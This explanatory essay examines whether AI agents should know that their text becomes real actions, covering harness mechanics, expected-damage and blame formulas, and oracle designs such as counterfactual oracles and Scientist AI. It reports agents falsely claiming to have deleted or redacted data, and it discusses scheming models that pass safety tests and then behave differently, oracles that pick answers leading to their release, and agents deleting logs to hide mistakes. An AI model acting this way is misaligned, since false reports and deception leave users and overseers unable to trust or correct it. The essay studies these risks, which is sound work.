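# Awareness that an AI system's outputs become actions in the world

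## How a model's text becomes an action, and what there is to know about it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Most people first used these programs as chatbots, where a person typed, the model answered, and the person decided what to do with the answer. Companies now also run the same models as agents. They connect the model to a second program, called the harness, which reads the model's text, carries out the parts marked as actions, and returns the results to the model. This lets an agent edit files, send email, book flights or pay invoices.

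The model produces only text. Software outside the model determines whether that text ends up on a screen, in a practice copy of a company's database or in the database itself, and a model that is wrong about where its text goes can do unintended damage. People disagree about the remedy. Some think an agent has to know that its outputs take effect, while others think a system is safer when the model does not know. A third view is that developers can tell a model what its outputs do without telling it anything about how they train and monitor it.

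### One command in two set-ups

A model might output `rm -r old_logs`. Running this command on a Linux or Mac computer deletes the folder `old_logs` and everything inside it, without moving them to the trash.

In the first set-up, a person in a chat window asks how to clear out old log files. The model writes a command and the chat software displays it, but no files are deleted unless the person runs it. The person may notice that the folder also holds last month's invoices, paste the command into the wrong window, or close the tab without using it.

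In the second set-up, the same request goes to an agent. The harness has already put a list of tools in the model's context (the text the model receives as input), including one that runs commands on a computer. The model now writes the deletion command inside a tool call, which is output in a fixed format that names the tool and gives its input. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) illustrates the next steps with a model that looks up the weather in Vienna. The application around the model executes the call, receives the data and adds it to the model's context, and the model then uses it to write an answer. With the deletion command, the harness recognises the format, extracts the command and passes it to the operating system, which deletes the folder. The harness then adds the result to the context and runs the model again. (A successful `rm` prints nothing, so the result may be little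 more than a blank line and a success code.) *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop of thought, action and observation, which the harness repeats without a person guiding each step.

The model's own computation is of the same kind in both set-ups. It assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, software picks one, and the process repeats. Jia, Kawaharazuka and Okada (2026), in *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs*, give a notation that makes the point easy to see. Write S for the function that takes a context to a response, M for the conversation so far and *u* for the user's new message. A chatbot's reply is then

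reply = S(M · *u*)

where the dot simply joins two pieces of text. An action adds steps after the model has finished. A function R parses the model's text *t* into values that a program can use (here, the command to run), a program A does something with those values, and the inverse of R turns the outcome back into text for the context:

action(*t*) = R⁻¹(A(R(*t*)))

The deletion happens in A. The function S is the same in both set-ups, and A is not one of its inputs. So if two contexts match token for token, the model gives the same probabilities to every continuation, whether A deletes a folder on a company's server, deletes it in a copy, or does not exist. Any difference in the model's behaviour must come from a difference in the context, or from training that taught the model what certain kinds of context usually mean.

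A list of tools in the context is a strong hint that something will execute a tool call, and developers, as Barolo notes, have fine-tuned models to produce such calls reliably. But a model can learn little from the list about whether the tools are real, since a real machine and an imitation of one can have the same description. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) ran four OpenAI models through the same 80 tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real ones such as web search and a calculator. The rate of tool calls was 84.7% both times. The real tools could do little harm, so the models had little reason to behave differently even if they could tell which tools were real. Still, a model makes its first call in any run before it has seen any results, and at that point the context may contain nothing that distinguishes real tools from simulated ones.

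The format of a model's text doesn't reliably show whether it will become an action. In most of Gurram's experiments, the harness executed instructions in lines of ordinary text beginning with the word "Action", whereas a correctly formed tool call in a chat window is only text. Some designs also put more steps between the model and the action. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an architecture in which one model plans, a separate module operates the tool, and the planner receives a summary. If the module deletes a folder, that summary is the planner's only evidence that the folder is gone.

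### What there is to know about the channel

A model's action channel is the route by which its output takes effect outside the conversation. Channel knowledge is what the model knows about that route, and "knows" need not imply an inner life. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) treats a model's knowledge about itself as something researchers can test through behaviour. On that approach, a model knows that its command will run to the extent that it can use that fact when choosing what to write.

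A model's output becomes an action only if something executes it. In a chat window, nothing does. A harness usually executes tool calls, but it may reject one as malformed or hold it until a person approves, so a model that has written a tool call has not necessarily acted. Van Duijn and colleagues recommend pausing for approval before irreversible actions.

The effect of an output also depends on which system it reaches and whose account it runs under. The deletion command might run in a throwaway simulation, in the practice copy that engineers call "staging", or on a live system, meaning one with real users, data or money. The operating system may block the command under a guest account, but the same command could remove a folder that forty people share if it runs under an administrator's account.

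The remaining question is whether anyone can undo the effect. The command itself has no undo, but a nightly backup might make recovery possible. Whether an effect can be undone depends on more than its reach. A deletion on a live server can be recovered from good backups, while an email sent from a practice copy cannot be recalled if somebody left the real address book in it. A model can also be right about one of these questions and wrong about another. For example, it may know that its commands run but be mistaken about where they run.

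People tend to confuse these questions with three others: whether anyone authorised the action, how the developer trained the model, and who is watching.

Authorisation is independent of the channel. A permanent deletion on a live system can be exactly what the owner of the files ordered, and a deletion in a harmless simulation can still break an explicit instruction. Knowing the channel helps the model judge how much is at stake if it has misread its orders. Facts about training and oversight are further removed. They include which behaviour earned reward, whether the present run will feed into further training, and who reads the logs. To avoid wiping a software firm's live server, a contractor needs to know which server is live, but not how the firm scores her performance reviews or whether there is a camera in the office.

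A model can't separate the question of what its actions reach from the question of who is watching as neatly as the contractor can, because an honest answer to the first may reveal something about the second. If a model learns that the file system in front of it is an imitation, a likely explanation is that someone is testing or training it. (A model's belief that it is under test is usually called evaluation awareness.) Ngo and colleagues list this inference among the ways a model might exploit its training. The model would work out whether its setting is the real world, recorded data or a simulation, and use that to assess which misbehaviour will be penalised. The inference is far from certain, since engineers routinely use staging copies for ordinary work and an evaluator can run a test on a real machine.

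### Situational awareness

Much of the worry about telling models where they are goes back to the broader idea of situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, including that it is a model, how its developer trained it and where it is running. The term in this sense comes from Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), an essay on how training with human feedback could lead to an AI takeover. Cotra meant a cluster of skills on a spectrum. Video-game characters, which give no sign of being aware of a world beyond the game, are at the bottom. Mice and dogs are further up, and schoolchildren, who can work out a good deal about their teachers, are higher still. Most of the essay's argument depends on the model's understanding of its training and of the people who grade it, but one of the skills Cotra lists is "understanding how your actions can affect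 the outside world", which is close to channel knowledge.

Ngo and colleagues, who credit Cotra, describe situational awareness as the ability to identify and use the abstract knowledge that applies to the model itself and its current context. In their account too, a model with a high degree of situational awareness would know "which interface it is using to interact with the world", along with what its supervisors are looking for and which algorithms and data its developers probably used.

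A year later the channel had dropped out. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, call a model situationally aware if it meets three conditions:

1. It knows in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like it.
2. It can recognise which of those stages it is in, where there is any difference to recognise.
3. This knowledge is self-locating, which is to say that the model connects it to itself.

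Berglund and colleagues explain the last condition with a story about Brad Pitt, who wakes with amnesia and reads a newspaper article about the actor Brad Pitt. If the article mentions that Pitt must take a daily medicine, he will not look for it until it occurs to him that he may be the man in the article. They were writing about tests and training, but the story applies equally well to the deletion command. A model may be able to explain exactly what a harness does with a tool call and still fail to recognize that the line it is writing is one.

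More recent definitions vary. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) sets out five levels, from recognising that one is an AI to predicting one's own behaviour. None of them is simply knowing that something executes the output. The fourth comes closest, but it concerns what a model's outputs mean for its own future existence, modification or deployment, not what they do to the user's folder. *AwarenessBench* (2026) follows an older usage from the engineer Mica Endsley, in which situational awareness is awareness of the surrounding environment, and awareness of oneself is a separate category. Channel knowledge would be a central case of situational awareness in that sense. Two people can therefore disagree about whether agents should have "situational awareness" only because they define the term differently.

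How much of this awareness models have is also in dispute. Ngo and colleagues found that an early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about topics such as its architecture and training. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, are unconvinced by evidence of this general kind, because a model may have memorised facts about itself just as it memorised capital cities. They rated the case for situational awareness "weakly implausible", but a more generous scoring of the same studies could have changed the rating to "weakly plausible". They also considered only systems available up to mid-2025. For both reasons, I would not put much weight on their rating for current models. In any case, questions about a model's architecture cannot show whether it expects its next command to run.

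Some people want models to have less situational awareness, mainly because of scheming, which means behaving well under observation in order to pursue other aims later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, makes situational awareness the first of three requirements for scheming. The model must understand that it is in training and what the training rewards, since it cannot set out to please a grader it doesn't know exists. It must also care about consequences that fall after the stretch of time over which training directly shapes its behaviour. Finally, it must conclude that earning reward now will bring it, or other AIs, more power later. Berglund and colleagues note that a model that recognises a safety test, and knows how such tests work, could pass on its first attempt and behave differently once in use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) extends the point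 to power-seeking in general, because a model may need to understand its own position well to make plans that succeed against people.

Channel knowledge provides very little of what Carlsmith's first requirement covers. A model can know that a command will delete files on a live disk without knowing what earned reward in training. But a schemer waiting for a moment when its actions count could use channel knowledge to recognize that moment. Carlsmith also doubts that developers could easily keep the rest of the required knowledge from a capable assistant. An assistant that handles someone's email and calendar needs to know a fair amount about the time, the user and the situation its actions affect, and if it can also browse the internet, it can read about the company that trained it. He thinks the case is weaker for coding, where a model may be able to do good work with less awareness of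 this kind. He considers trying to avoid such awareness worth exploring, but wouldn't rely on it.

### Two opposite errors

A model can be wrong about whether its text becomes an action. It can act while believing that nothing will happen, or believe that it has acted when nothing happened.

Suppose the model writes the deletion command as an illustration, or as part of what it takes to be an exercise, and the harness runs it on a live disk. The model may have been wrong about execution (it took its output for mere text) or about reach (it took the disk for a copy). A milder mistake concerns reversal, where the model expects a real effect but counts on a backup that does not exist. The folder is gone in every case. These mistakes are hard to catch because the record of a mistaken deletion can look exactly like the record of an intended one. Any trace of the mistake will probably be in the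 chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts or answers.

The opposite error is easier to document, because anyone can compare the model's report with the log. In Gurram's main experiments, the harness ended a run as soon as it found a line marked as the final answer, but a model could write an action and a final answer in the same output. When a model did so, the harness accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the action. The answer could still report a result, such as a temperature or a new calendar entry, that no tool had returned. Depending on the model, between 0% and 42.5% of runs ended with an invented result. Much of this came from the particular combination of model and harness. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, issued tool calls in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% when it used a built-in format for them.

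"Believing" may be too strong a word for that case, where the model perhaps just continued the transcript it expected to see. In other cases, the agent had a chance to notice the failure. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deceptive behaviour in agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked to clean up a Gmail account. It used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. The benchmark counts this as deception, but it might equally be a mistake, and the false report alone is not enough to tell which. The difference matters for the remedy, because better information about the channel will not prevent deliberate false reports.

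Ordinary users also encounter agents that misrepresent what they have done. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, 10.3% of the reports describe this problem. One user found that one of 15 files had no working update, although the agent had reported that it did.

This second error is sometimes harmless, since nothing happened, but it does harm when the missing action was a safeguard. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes an example in which an agent falsely claimed to have redacted a file. It also describes an agent on a booking site that claimed to see the reservation details while the browser still showed the payment page, and then took real steps based on what it had imagined. An imagined action can also make a harmful real one seem safe. For example, an agent might delete old_logs because it wrongly believes it has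 backed it up.

No fixed assumption can replace knowledge of what happens to a model's outputs. A model that always assumes its outputs take effect, or always assumes they don't, will be wrong in some set-ups. To avoid both errors, it has to adjust its expectations to the set-up, which it can do only if its context contains information about that set-up.

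## The case that an agent must know its outputs take effect

The main argument that an agent must know its outputs take effect is that it cannot foresee damage otherwise. A model may know that `rm` bypasses the trash and that a company without backups may never recover its records. It will still see no danger in writing `rm -r old_logs` if it thinks nothing will run the command.

### Expected damage

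The argument is easier to examine as a product of three factors:

expected damage = P(executed) × P(live target, given execution) × loss

The first factor is the probability that something runs the output. The second is the probability that the output, if run, reaches a live system. A practice copy that can send email to real customers counts as live. The loss is the severity of the harm, which is lower if someone can undo it.

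To foresee damage, an agent has to use its own estimates of these factors. If it sets either probability to zero, the product is zero and it expects no damage, however large the loss, but the actual damage doesn't depend on what it expects. Teaching the agent more about deletion or payments doesn't help, because that only improves its estimate of the loss.

The probability doesn't have to be exactly zero for this to go wrong. Suppose a clean-up command saves $500 of an engineer's time if it runs on a practice copy, as intended, and costs $200,000 if the target turns out to be live. Write *q* for the probability that the target is live. Running the command without checking has an expected value of

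(1 − *q*) × $500 − *q* × $200,000

This is positive only if *q* is below 1 in 401, or about 0.25%. An agent that puts the chance of a live target at 5% expects to gain $475 and lose $10,000, so it should stop, even though the command would do no harm 19 times out of 20. Experience is a poor guide here because an agent that ran the command every time would have a 36% chance of completing twenty runs without an accident.

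P(executed) does not appear in this calculation because both the benefit and the damage depend on execution. It matters when the model has some other reason to write the command. Suppose a user asks for an example, which is worth $1 whether or not anything runs it. With a 5% chance that the target is live, the model should write the command only if the chance of execution is below about 1 in 9,500. The chance may well be that low in an ordinary chat window, but not in a harness that executes whatever looks like a command, and the model can't tell which of the two it is in by reasoning further about deletion.

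An agent that assumed every target was live would prevent the accident, but it would also refuse commands worth running. If only one target in a thousand is live, running the command is worth about $300 on average, and the cautious agent gives that up every time. Developers whose agents refuse most routine work will be tempted to switch the caution off.

### Finding out before acting

An agent that stops at 5% need not abandon the task, because it can check what the target is. A perfect check would let it run the command in the 95% of cases where the target is a copy, so the check is worth up to $475. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) say a fact has "value of information" if a decision-maker could do better by observing it before deciding. Whether the target is live has a lot of value in this sense, but only to an agent that thinks its command might run. If nothing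 will run the command, the answer can't affect the outcome, so the agent has no reason to check.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a program that inspects shell commands before they run. Over 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones. It looked for errors such as bad syntax and missing programs, so a correctly written deletion aimed at the wrong server could pass. Suppose a check for live targets had the same error rates. If the agent started with a 5% estimate that the target was live and the check raised no alarm, the chance would fall to 0.245%. That is just under the threshold for going ahead when the possible loss is 400 times the gain. Running the command only after a pass would gain only about $7.50 on average, before paying for the check.

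*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar calculation in a layer of software between an agent and its tools. For each proposed tool call, the layer multiplies the probability that the call is wrong by how serious the error would be. Depending on the result, it executes the call, verifies it, tries it in a sandbox (an isolated copy), asks the user what they meant, seeks a person's approval or declines. A search and an irreversible money transfer might both have a 20% chance of being wrong, but a wrong search is easy to repeat.

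Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of allocating this scrutiny in a simulation, giving each the same amount of computing. When the layer ranked calls only by their chance of being wrong, 14.75% of runs included at least one seriously harmful error. CASEL reduced this to 7.02%. Ranking calls by the probability of error multiplied by its consequence did slightly better, at 5.82%, but sent more calls to a person for approval. Ranking by consequence alone did best on this measure, at 4.38%, but produced more total harm than ranking by the product and completed fewer tasks. When CASEL could only verify calls, and couldn't match its response to whether an action was reversible, the rate rose to 15.53%. They assumed how well each safeguard works (approval, for example, removed 96% of errors), so the figures are useful only for comparing the rules. The results suggest that knowing what an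 action can affect, and whether anyone can undo it, matters at least as much as knowing how likely it is to be wrong.

In CASEL, the layer estimates consequences using information about each tool that the model does not hold. So perhaps only the harness needs information about where outputs go and what they do. This objection has some force for single actions, but the layer judges one proposed call at a time and cannot write a better plan. A model that does not know why a deletion is dangerous may respond to a refusal by trying to make the same deletion another way.

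An agent also needs to consider the effects of its actions before it takes them. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, gives the example of a request to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. A sensible agent checks that the seat is available before it cancels the original flight. Some of the agents tested took the irreversible step first and then claimed to have refused.

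Agents can also misjudge how likely it is that an earlier output took effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) examines tool calls that take effect but return an error or a timeout. For example, if the connection drops after an agent pays an invoice, the agent may assume the payment failed and pay again. The paper proposes a wrapper that checks whether the intended result already exists before the agent retries, which improved reliability without any change to the model.

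Imagining what an action would do is no substitute for checking. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) found, in a simulated household, that much of the benefit of imagining outcomes came from restating, at the moment of choice, what the agent already knew. Restating could help an agent that has read the server's name and forgotten it, but it can't supply a name the agent never read. An agent that trusts an optimistic simulation may also act when the conditions for success do not hold.

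### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic addresses the second factor in its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, a document that describes how the models should behave and why. In the guidance on obstacles during long tasks, Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful about concluding that a situation is unreal, to consider what would be at stake if it were real, and to err on the side of caution. In terms of the formula, Claude should be slow to set the probability of a live target near zero, and slower still when the loss would be large. This caution makes missing information less dangerous, but Claude must still work out from its context which targets are live.

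### Agents as systems that respond to their effects

Some attempts to define an agent also link acting to knowing one's effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing an action in each situation) if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block it perfectly, but it would not change shape if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

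Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and it slides the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gives the mouse a 70% chance of getting the cheese and going left gives it 30%, so it goes right. If the cheese were usually on the left instead, and the mouse knew this, it would go left. It would also go left if the cheese were still usually on the right but the ice made it slide the wrong way more than half the time. If its choice had no effect on where it ended up, it would have no reason to respond to the cheese's location.

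That last case corresponds to P(executed) = 0. Kenton and colleagues also analyse a case closer to the harness, in which a human can override an agent's decision before it affects the world. They represent the possibly overridden decision as a separate variable between the choice and its effect. An agent that ignores how this variable works will generally make worse choices. A harness sits in the same place between a model's text and the user's files.

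Kenton and colleagues think that most policies produced by reinforcement learning (training by reward) do not meet this definition, because the policy is frozen after training and will not adapt if its actions start to have different effects. On their view, the agent is usually the training process together with the policy. Language models complicate this, since a model with frozen weights can still change its behaviour when its context changes. Kenton and colleagues note that one can simply tell people when the consequences of their actions change. One can tell a language model too, but if nobody does and nothing else in the context reveals the change, a frozen model will treat the live server exactly as it treated the copy.

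This definition supports only the claim that a system cannot adjust its behavior to consequences it has no means of detecting. It doesn't prove that knowing its outputs take effect makes a system safe. An agent may adapt in order to do more damage, and something that isn't an agent, such as a falling rock, can also do damage.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calls an AI "grounded" in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of each available decision match the real effects. An AI grounded in one environment may not be grounded in another. The paper also proves that if a grounded AI learns that part of its environment has changed, but not how, an observer who has seen only its past behaviour cannot rule out any of its possible decisions. A vague warning that "things may be different here" would therefore give developers little assurance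 about what the agent will do. Naming the server that its commands reach would give both the agent and its developers more information.

### Blame depends on what the agent believed

Law and ordinary morality also connect responsibility with foresight. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn this connection into a calculation. To deserve blame for an outcome, an agent must have thought, before acting, that its action might affect that outcome. The degree of blame for choosing action *a* when *b* was available is

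blame = max(0, P(harm if *a*) − P(harm if *b*)) × (*N* − extra cost of *b*) / *N*

The probabilities are the agent's own, at least to begin with. The extra cost is zero if *b* costs no more than *a*. *N* is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger *N* is, the less the extra cost reduces blame. The agent's overall degree of blame is the highest figure that any alternative gives.

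The agent that ran the command despite believing there was a 5% chance of a live target was reckless. If leaving the folder alone would have cost nothing extra, its degree of blame for the lost data is 0.05. If its only alternative was a check costing $50 more, and *N* is 1,000, its degree of blame falls slightly, to 0.0475. An agent that was mistakenly certain nothing would run has a degree of blame of zero.

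Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that ignorance does not always excuse a person from blame. They describe a driver who has had several beers and sincerely thinks an accident unlikely, and a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warning that would have saved the patient. In such cases, they would base blame on the probabilities the person ought to have had. For a model, that standard depends on what was in its context. If the server's name marked it as live and the model overlooked this, we should judge the model by the risk a careful reader would have estimated. If the context contained no clue, even a careful reader might have put the risk very low, and the fault would seem to lie with whoever set up the harness.

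The calculation is useful even to readers who doubt that a language model can deserve blame, because it separates a failure to use channel knowledge from a failure to provide it. But it omits the size of the loss, so a 5% risk to a scratch file and a 5% risk to a company's records get the same score if the alternatives are equally burdensome. An agent still needs the expected-damage formula to decide how careful to be.

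### Foresight does not supply concern

An agent can foresee harm without caring about it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows how separate the two are. It measures harm against what would have happened if the agent had taken some default action. For example, a disease might kill half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but only the second kills people who would have lived without it (10% of all patients).

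Richens and colleagues then give harm its own weight. Compared with the default, an action is worth

benefit − (1 + λ) × harm

where λ (lambda) measures how averse the agent is to causing harm. In the clean-up example, with "do not run it" as the default and a 5% chance of a live target, the expected benefit is $475 and the expected harm is $10,000. Different values of λ then lead to different choices:

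| λ | Attitude to harm | Value of running the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts harm double | −$19,525 | Stop |
| 0 | Trades harm and benefit equally | −$9,525 | Stop |
| −1 | Gives harm no weight | $475 | Run |
| −2 | Counts harm as a gain | $10,475 | Run |

All four agents have the same knowledge of where their outputs go, and two of them still run the command. The objection is therefore correct that this knowledge is not enough to stop an agent. Some tested agents have carried on even after writing that the harm would be real.

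If all four instead believe there is no chance of a live target, the expected harm is zero, so λ makes no difference and each agent values the command at $500. The most careful agent in the table then behaves exactly like the most malicious one. Training a model to care about damage is therefore partly wasted if the model cannot tell when damage is possible. The objection shows that channel knowledge is not enough without concern, and the same arithmetic shows that the reverse is also true.

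### The same foresight serves harmful plans

The agent in the bottom row of the table raises a harder problem. If a developer tells it which server is live, it would use that information to choose a target. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention supports the same point, because under it an agent can intend to bring about an outcome only if it considers that outcome possible. An agent that is certain its text will never run therefore cannot intend to destroy anything by writing it.

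Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can have an incentive to control some part of the world only if a causal path leads from its decision, through that part, to whatever the agent is trying to maximise. Suppose an agent earns reward for freeing disk space. Deleting files lies on the path to that reward. Losing a customer's records may be a side effect, in which case the agent has no incentive to destroy the records as such, but no incentive to protect them either. If the agent also gains by hiding an earlier mistake, the logs that record the mistake lie on a path to its goal, and it has a reason to delete them.

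In both cases the incentive comes from the goal and from how the world is arranged, and knowing that its outputs take effect lets the agent act on that incentive. Taking this knowledge away would hinder an agent that wants to hide its mistake, but it would also remove the only warning available to an agent about to delete a customer's records by accident. Everitt and colleagues' method can identify possible incentives but not compare their strength, so it can't show which danger is greater.

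Whether an agent should know that its outputs take effect depends on how often agents have harmful goals, how often well-meaning agents misjudge their targets, and how much damage each kind of failure does. If nearly all the danger comes from mistakes, withholding this knowledge makes things worse. But someone who expects capable models to pursue harmful goals in secret can accept the expected-damage argument and still prefer an agent that does not know when its outputs take effect.

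## The case that a system is safer if it does not know

A careful agent can become dangerous if it does not know what effects it has, but the same ignorance also prevents a malicious agent from using those effects to do harm. Several researchers have tried to design AI systems that use this ignorance as a safeguard.

Most of their designs are for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle has no tools, but its answers still change what people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, show the danger with a deliberately pessimistic model. The oracle picks one answer from a list, and at least one answer on the list would lead people to release it from its confinement. Release brings the highest possible reward, so in this model any intelligent oracle will pick such an answer, whatever the question.

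To pick an answer because it would serve a goal, an oracle has to represent how the answer would influence the reader and how that influence would serve the goal. A system that does not represent its influence on the world cannot plan to use it, even if it has bad goals that nobody has noticed. This argument applies to planned harm but not to accidents.

### An oracle with no "me" in its model

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a post he labels preliminary brainstorming, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes a system that learns to predict missing pieces of data (perhaps all the data on the internet) and builds a model of the world in the process. The model can contain almost anything except a concept of "me". For example, if the system runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, its model may include, from news stories, an AI project on a supercomputer in Mexico, but not the fact that this project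 is the system itself.

Such a system cannot recognise that a question is addressed to it, so Byrnes would use ordinary software to search the model instead. To look for a cancer cure, the software would find the most likely scenario in which somebody discovers one in the next ten years. The output might describe university scientists combining two therapies, and people could then try that combination.

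The next question is harder because newspapers have now covered the oracle. The least unlikely way to find an Alzheimer's cure may be for scientists in Mexico to ask their famous oracle for one. The system would then be predicting its own answer from the outside, using an imperfect model of itself. If that model wrongly represented the oracle as manipulative, the predicted answer would be manipulative too. Byrnes thinks this error is extremely unlikely, but he would avoid it by asking for a cure found by people with no access to any AI oracle.

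Byrnes also worries that the system might leave something important out of a scenario. For example, it might describe a cancer cure without mentioning that the cure is also a plague, because the plague was left out of its model as an irrelevant detail. He would ask follow-up questions, such as how the cure affects lifespan, and trust that the answers might be wrong but would not be manipulative. That is an advantage over an oracle that is trying to deceive, but it depends on somebody thinking of the right question before anyone is treated.

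Another option is to let the oracle model itself but make it certain that its outputs affect neither the world it observes nor its own later states. It would write correct answers because it values writing them, not because it expects anyone to read them. If it accidentally took over other computers and they sent it the result of a long calculation, it could not conclude that it had caused this. It would probably infer that another machine just like it was responsible.

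This false belief has its own risks. The oracle might coordinate with the machine it imagines by doing what that machine should do to escape, and so escape too. It might also expect people to read the imagined machine's forecasts, and settle on forecasts that come true only because people read them.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke leave the oracle's knowledge alone and change its reward. Most of the time, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero and only then read its answer. Occasionally, at random, software hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. Write *F* for the quantity people want to know, *o* for the oracle's answer, and *I* for a number that is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. Then

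reward = *I* × S(*F*, *o*)

where S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the oracle gets the highest expected score by reporting what it really expects. One example is −(*F* − *o*)². Because only erasures count, the best answer is the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer. An answer that tricks its readers earns nothing, because the reward is zero whenever there are readers.

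This "counterfactual oracle" can know anything, including that people read most of its answers and how they react, provided that it cares only about its reward. Rubi and Johannes, who studied oracles in the SERI MATS research programme, argue that an oracle's safety comes from "consequence-blindness", which means choosing a prediction without considering its effects. Asking about an imaginary world does not guarantee this. A person asked whether Harry Potter could beat Superman knows that the fight is fictional, but may still choose an answer to impress friends.

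The design is also expensive because it requires real tests. A hospital that asks whether a medical treatment will work has to be willing to test it even when an erasure hides the oracle's answer, since otherwise there is no result to score. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so the operators do not have to hide any real answers.

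### Forecasts that make themselves true

The counterfactual oracle correctly answers a question that is slightly different from the one people usually have in mind. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI forecast *x* of the chance that a bank will suffer a run. Worried readers withdraw their money, and the chance becomes

0.1 + 0.8*x*

The chance is 0.1 if nobody reads the forecast, and 0.1 + 0.8*x* if the newspaper prints a forecast of *x*. A printed forecast is accurate only if it equals the chance it produces, so *x* must equal 0.1 + 0.8*x*. The only solution is 0.5, which is called a fixed point. The counterfactual oracle gives 0.1, and once the newspaper prints that, the true chance is 0.18.

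That may look like a poor result, but consider an oracle that understands its influence and earns reward for accuracy. Count a run as 1 and no run as 0, and penalise each forecast by its expected squared error:

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.154 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.100 |

The accurate forecast has the largest penalty. The oracle gets the smallest penalty by announcing either that a run is impossible or that it is certain, and both announcements are false. Their penalties are equal, although the first leaves the bank with a 10% chance of a run and the second with a 90% chance. If runs were slightly more predictable than this formula implies, the oracle could lower its penalty by causing one.

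Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule. For each rule, there are situations in which exactly one forecast is accurate but another has a better expected score. Under fairly mild conditions, and leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate. When there are two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a carefully chosen scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to accuracy. With three or more outcomes, their bounds on the error can't be made arbitrarily small.

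Accuracy may also fail to determine the most important matter, which is how likely the forecast makes the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example of a bank with three accurate forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, each of which produces exactly the chance it states. Squared error would give an oracle choosing among them no reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.9, because both have an expected squared error of 0.09.

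Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts that investors did not see, but not on those they did. For example, a company that would make 6 if investors saw no forecast would make 7.8 if they saw a forecast of 6. The accurate forecast to publish would have been 10.5.

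People sometimes need the counterfactual answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that someone who asks about future risks wants predictions that turn out false because people act on them. If a regulator learns that a bank has a 90% chance of a run unless somebody intervenes, it does not matter that intervening will make the forecast wrong.

### Scientist AI, with and without ignorance

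*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described a more detailed design called Scientist AI. The design has since changed, but this version had "no built-in situational awareness" and no persistent goals. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The system would keep no memory between queries. Users would avoid mentioning the AI in a query. If they had to mention it, they would ask about a world in which its answer has no influence, perhaps because someone deletes the answer immediately.

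This resembles the counterfactual oracle without the real erasures. But if the imaginary world flatly contradicts the training data, the probability the user requested is undefined, so any answer satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues worried that a hidden agent inside the system could then choose answers to influence events, so they proposed that a second copy of the system check whether revealing an answer would do harm.

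The 2026 version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues), no longer relies on the system's ignorance. It requires the central component, the Predictor, to be able to forecast the effects of releasing its own forecasts, but aims to ensure that it has no stake in those effects. Developers train it on a fixed dataset, and training must never reward, penalise or select a Predictor for the effects its answers would have.

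They also change the data. They record a claim X on a web page as something a particular source asserted at a particular time, and the Predictor separately estimates whether X is true. They want the Predictor to explain people's goals and lies without imitating them.

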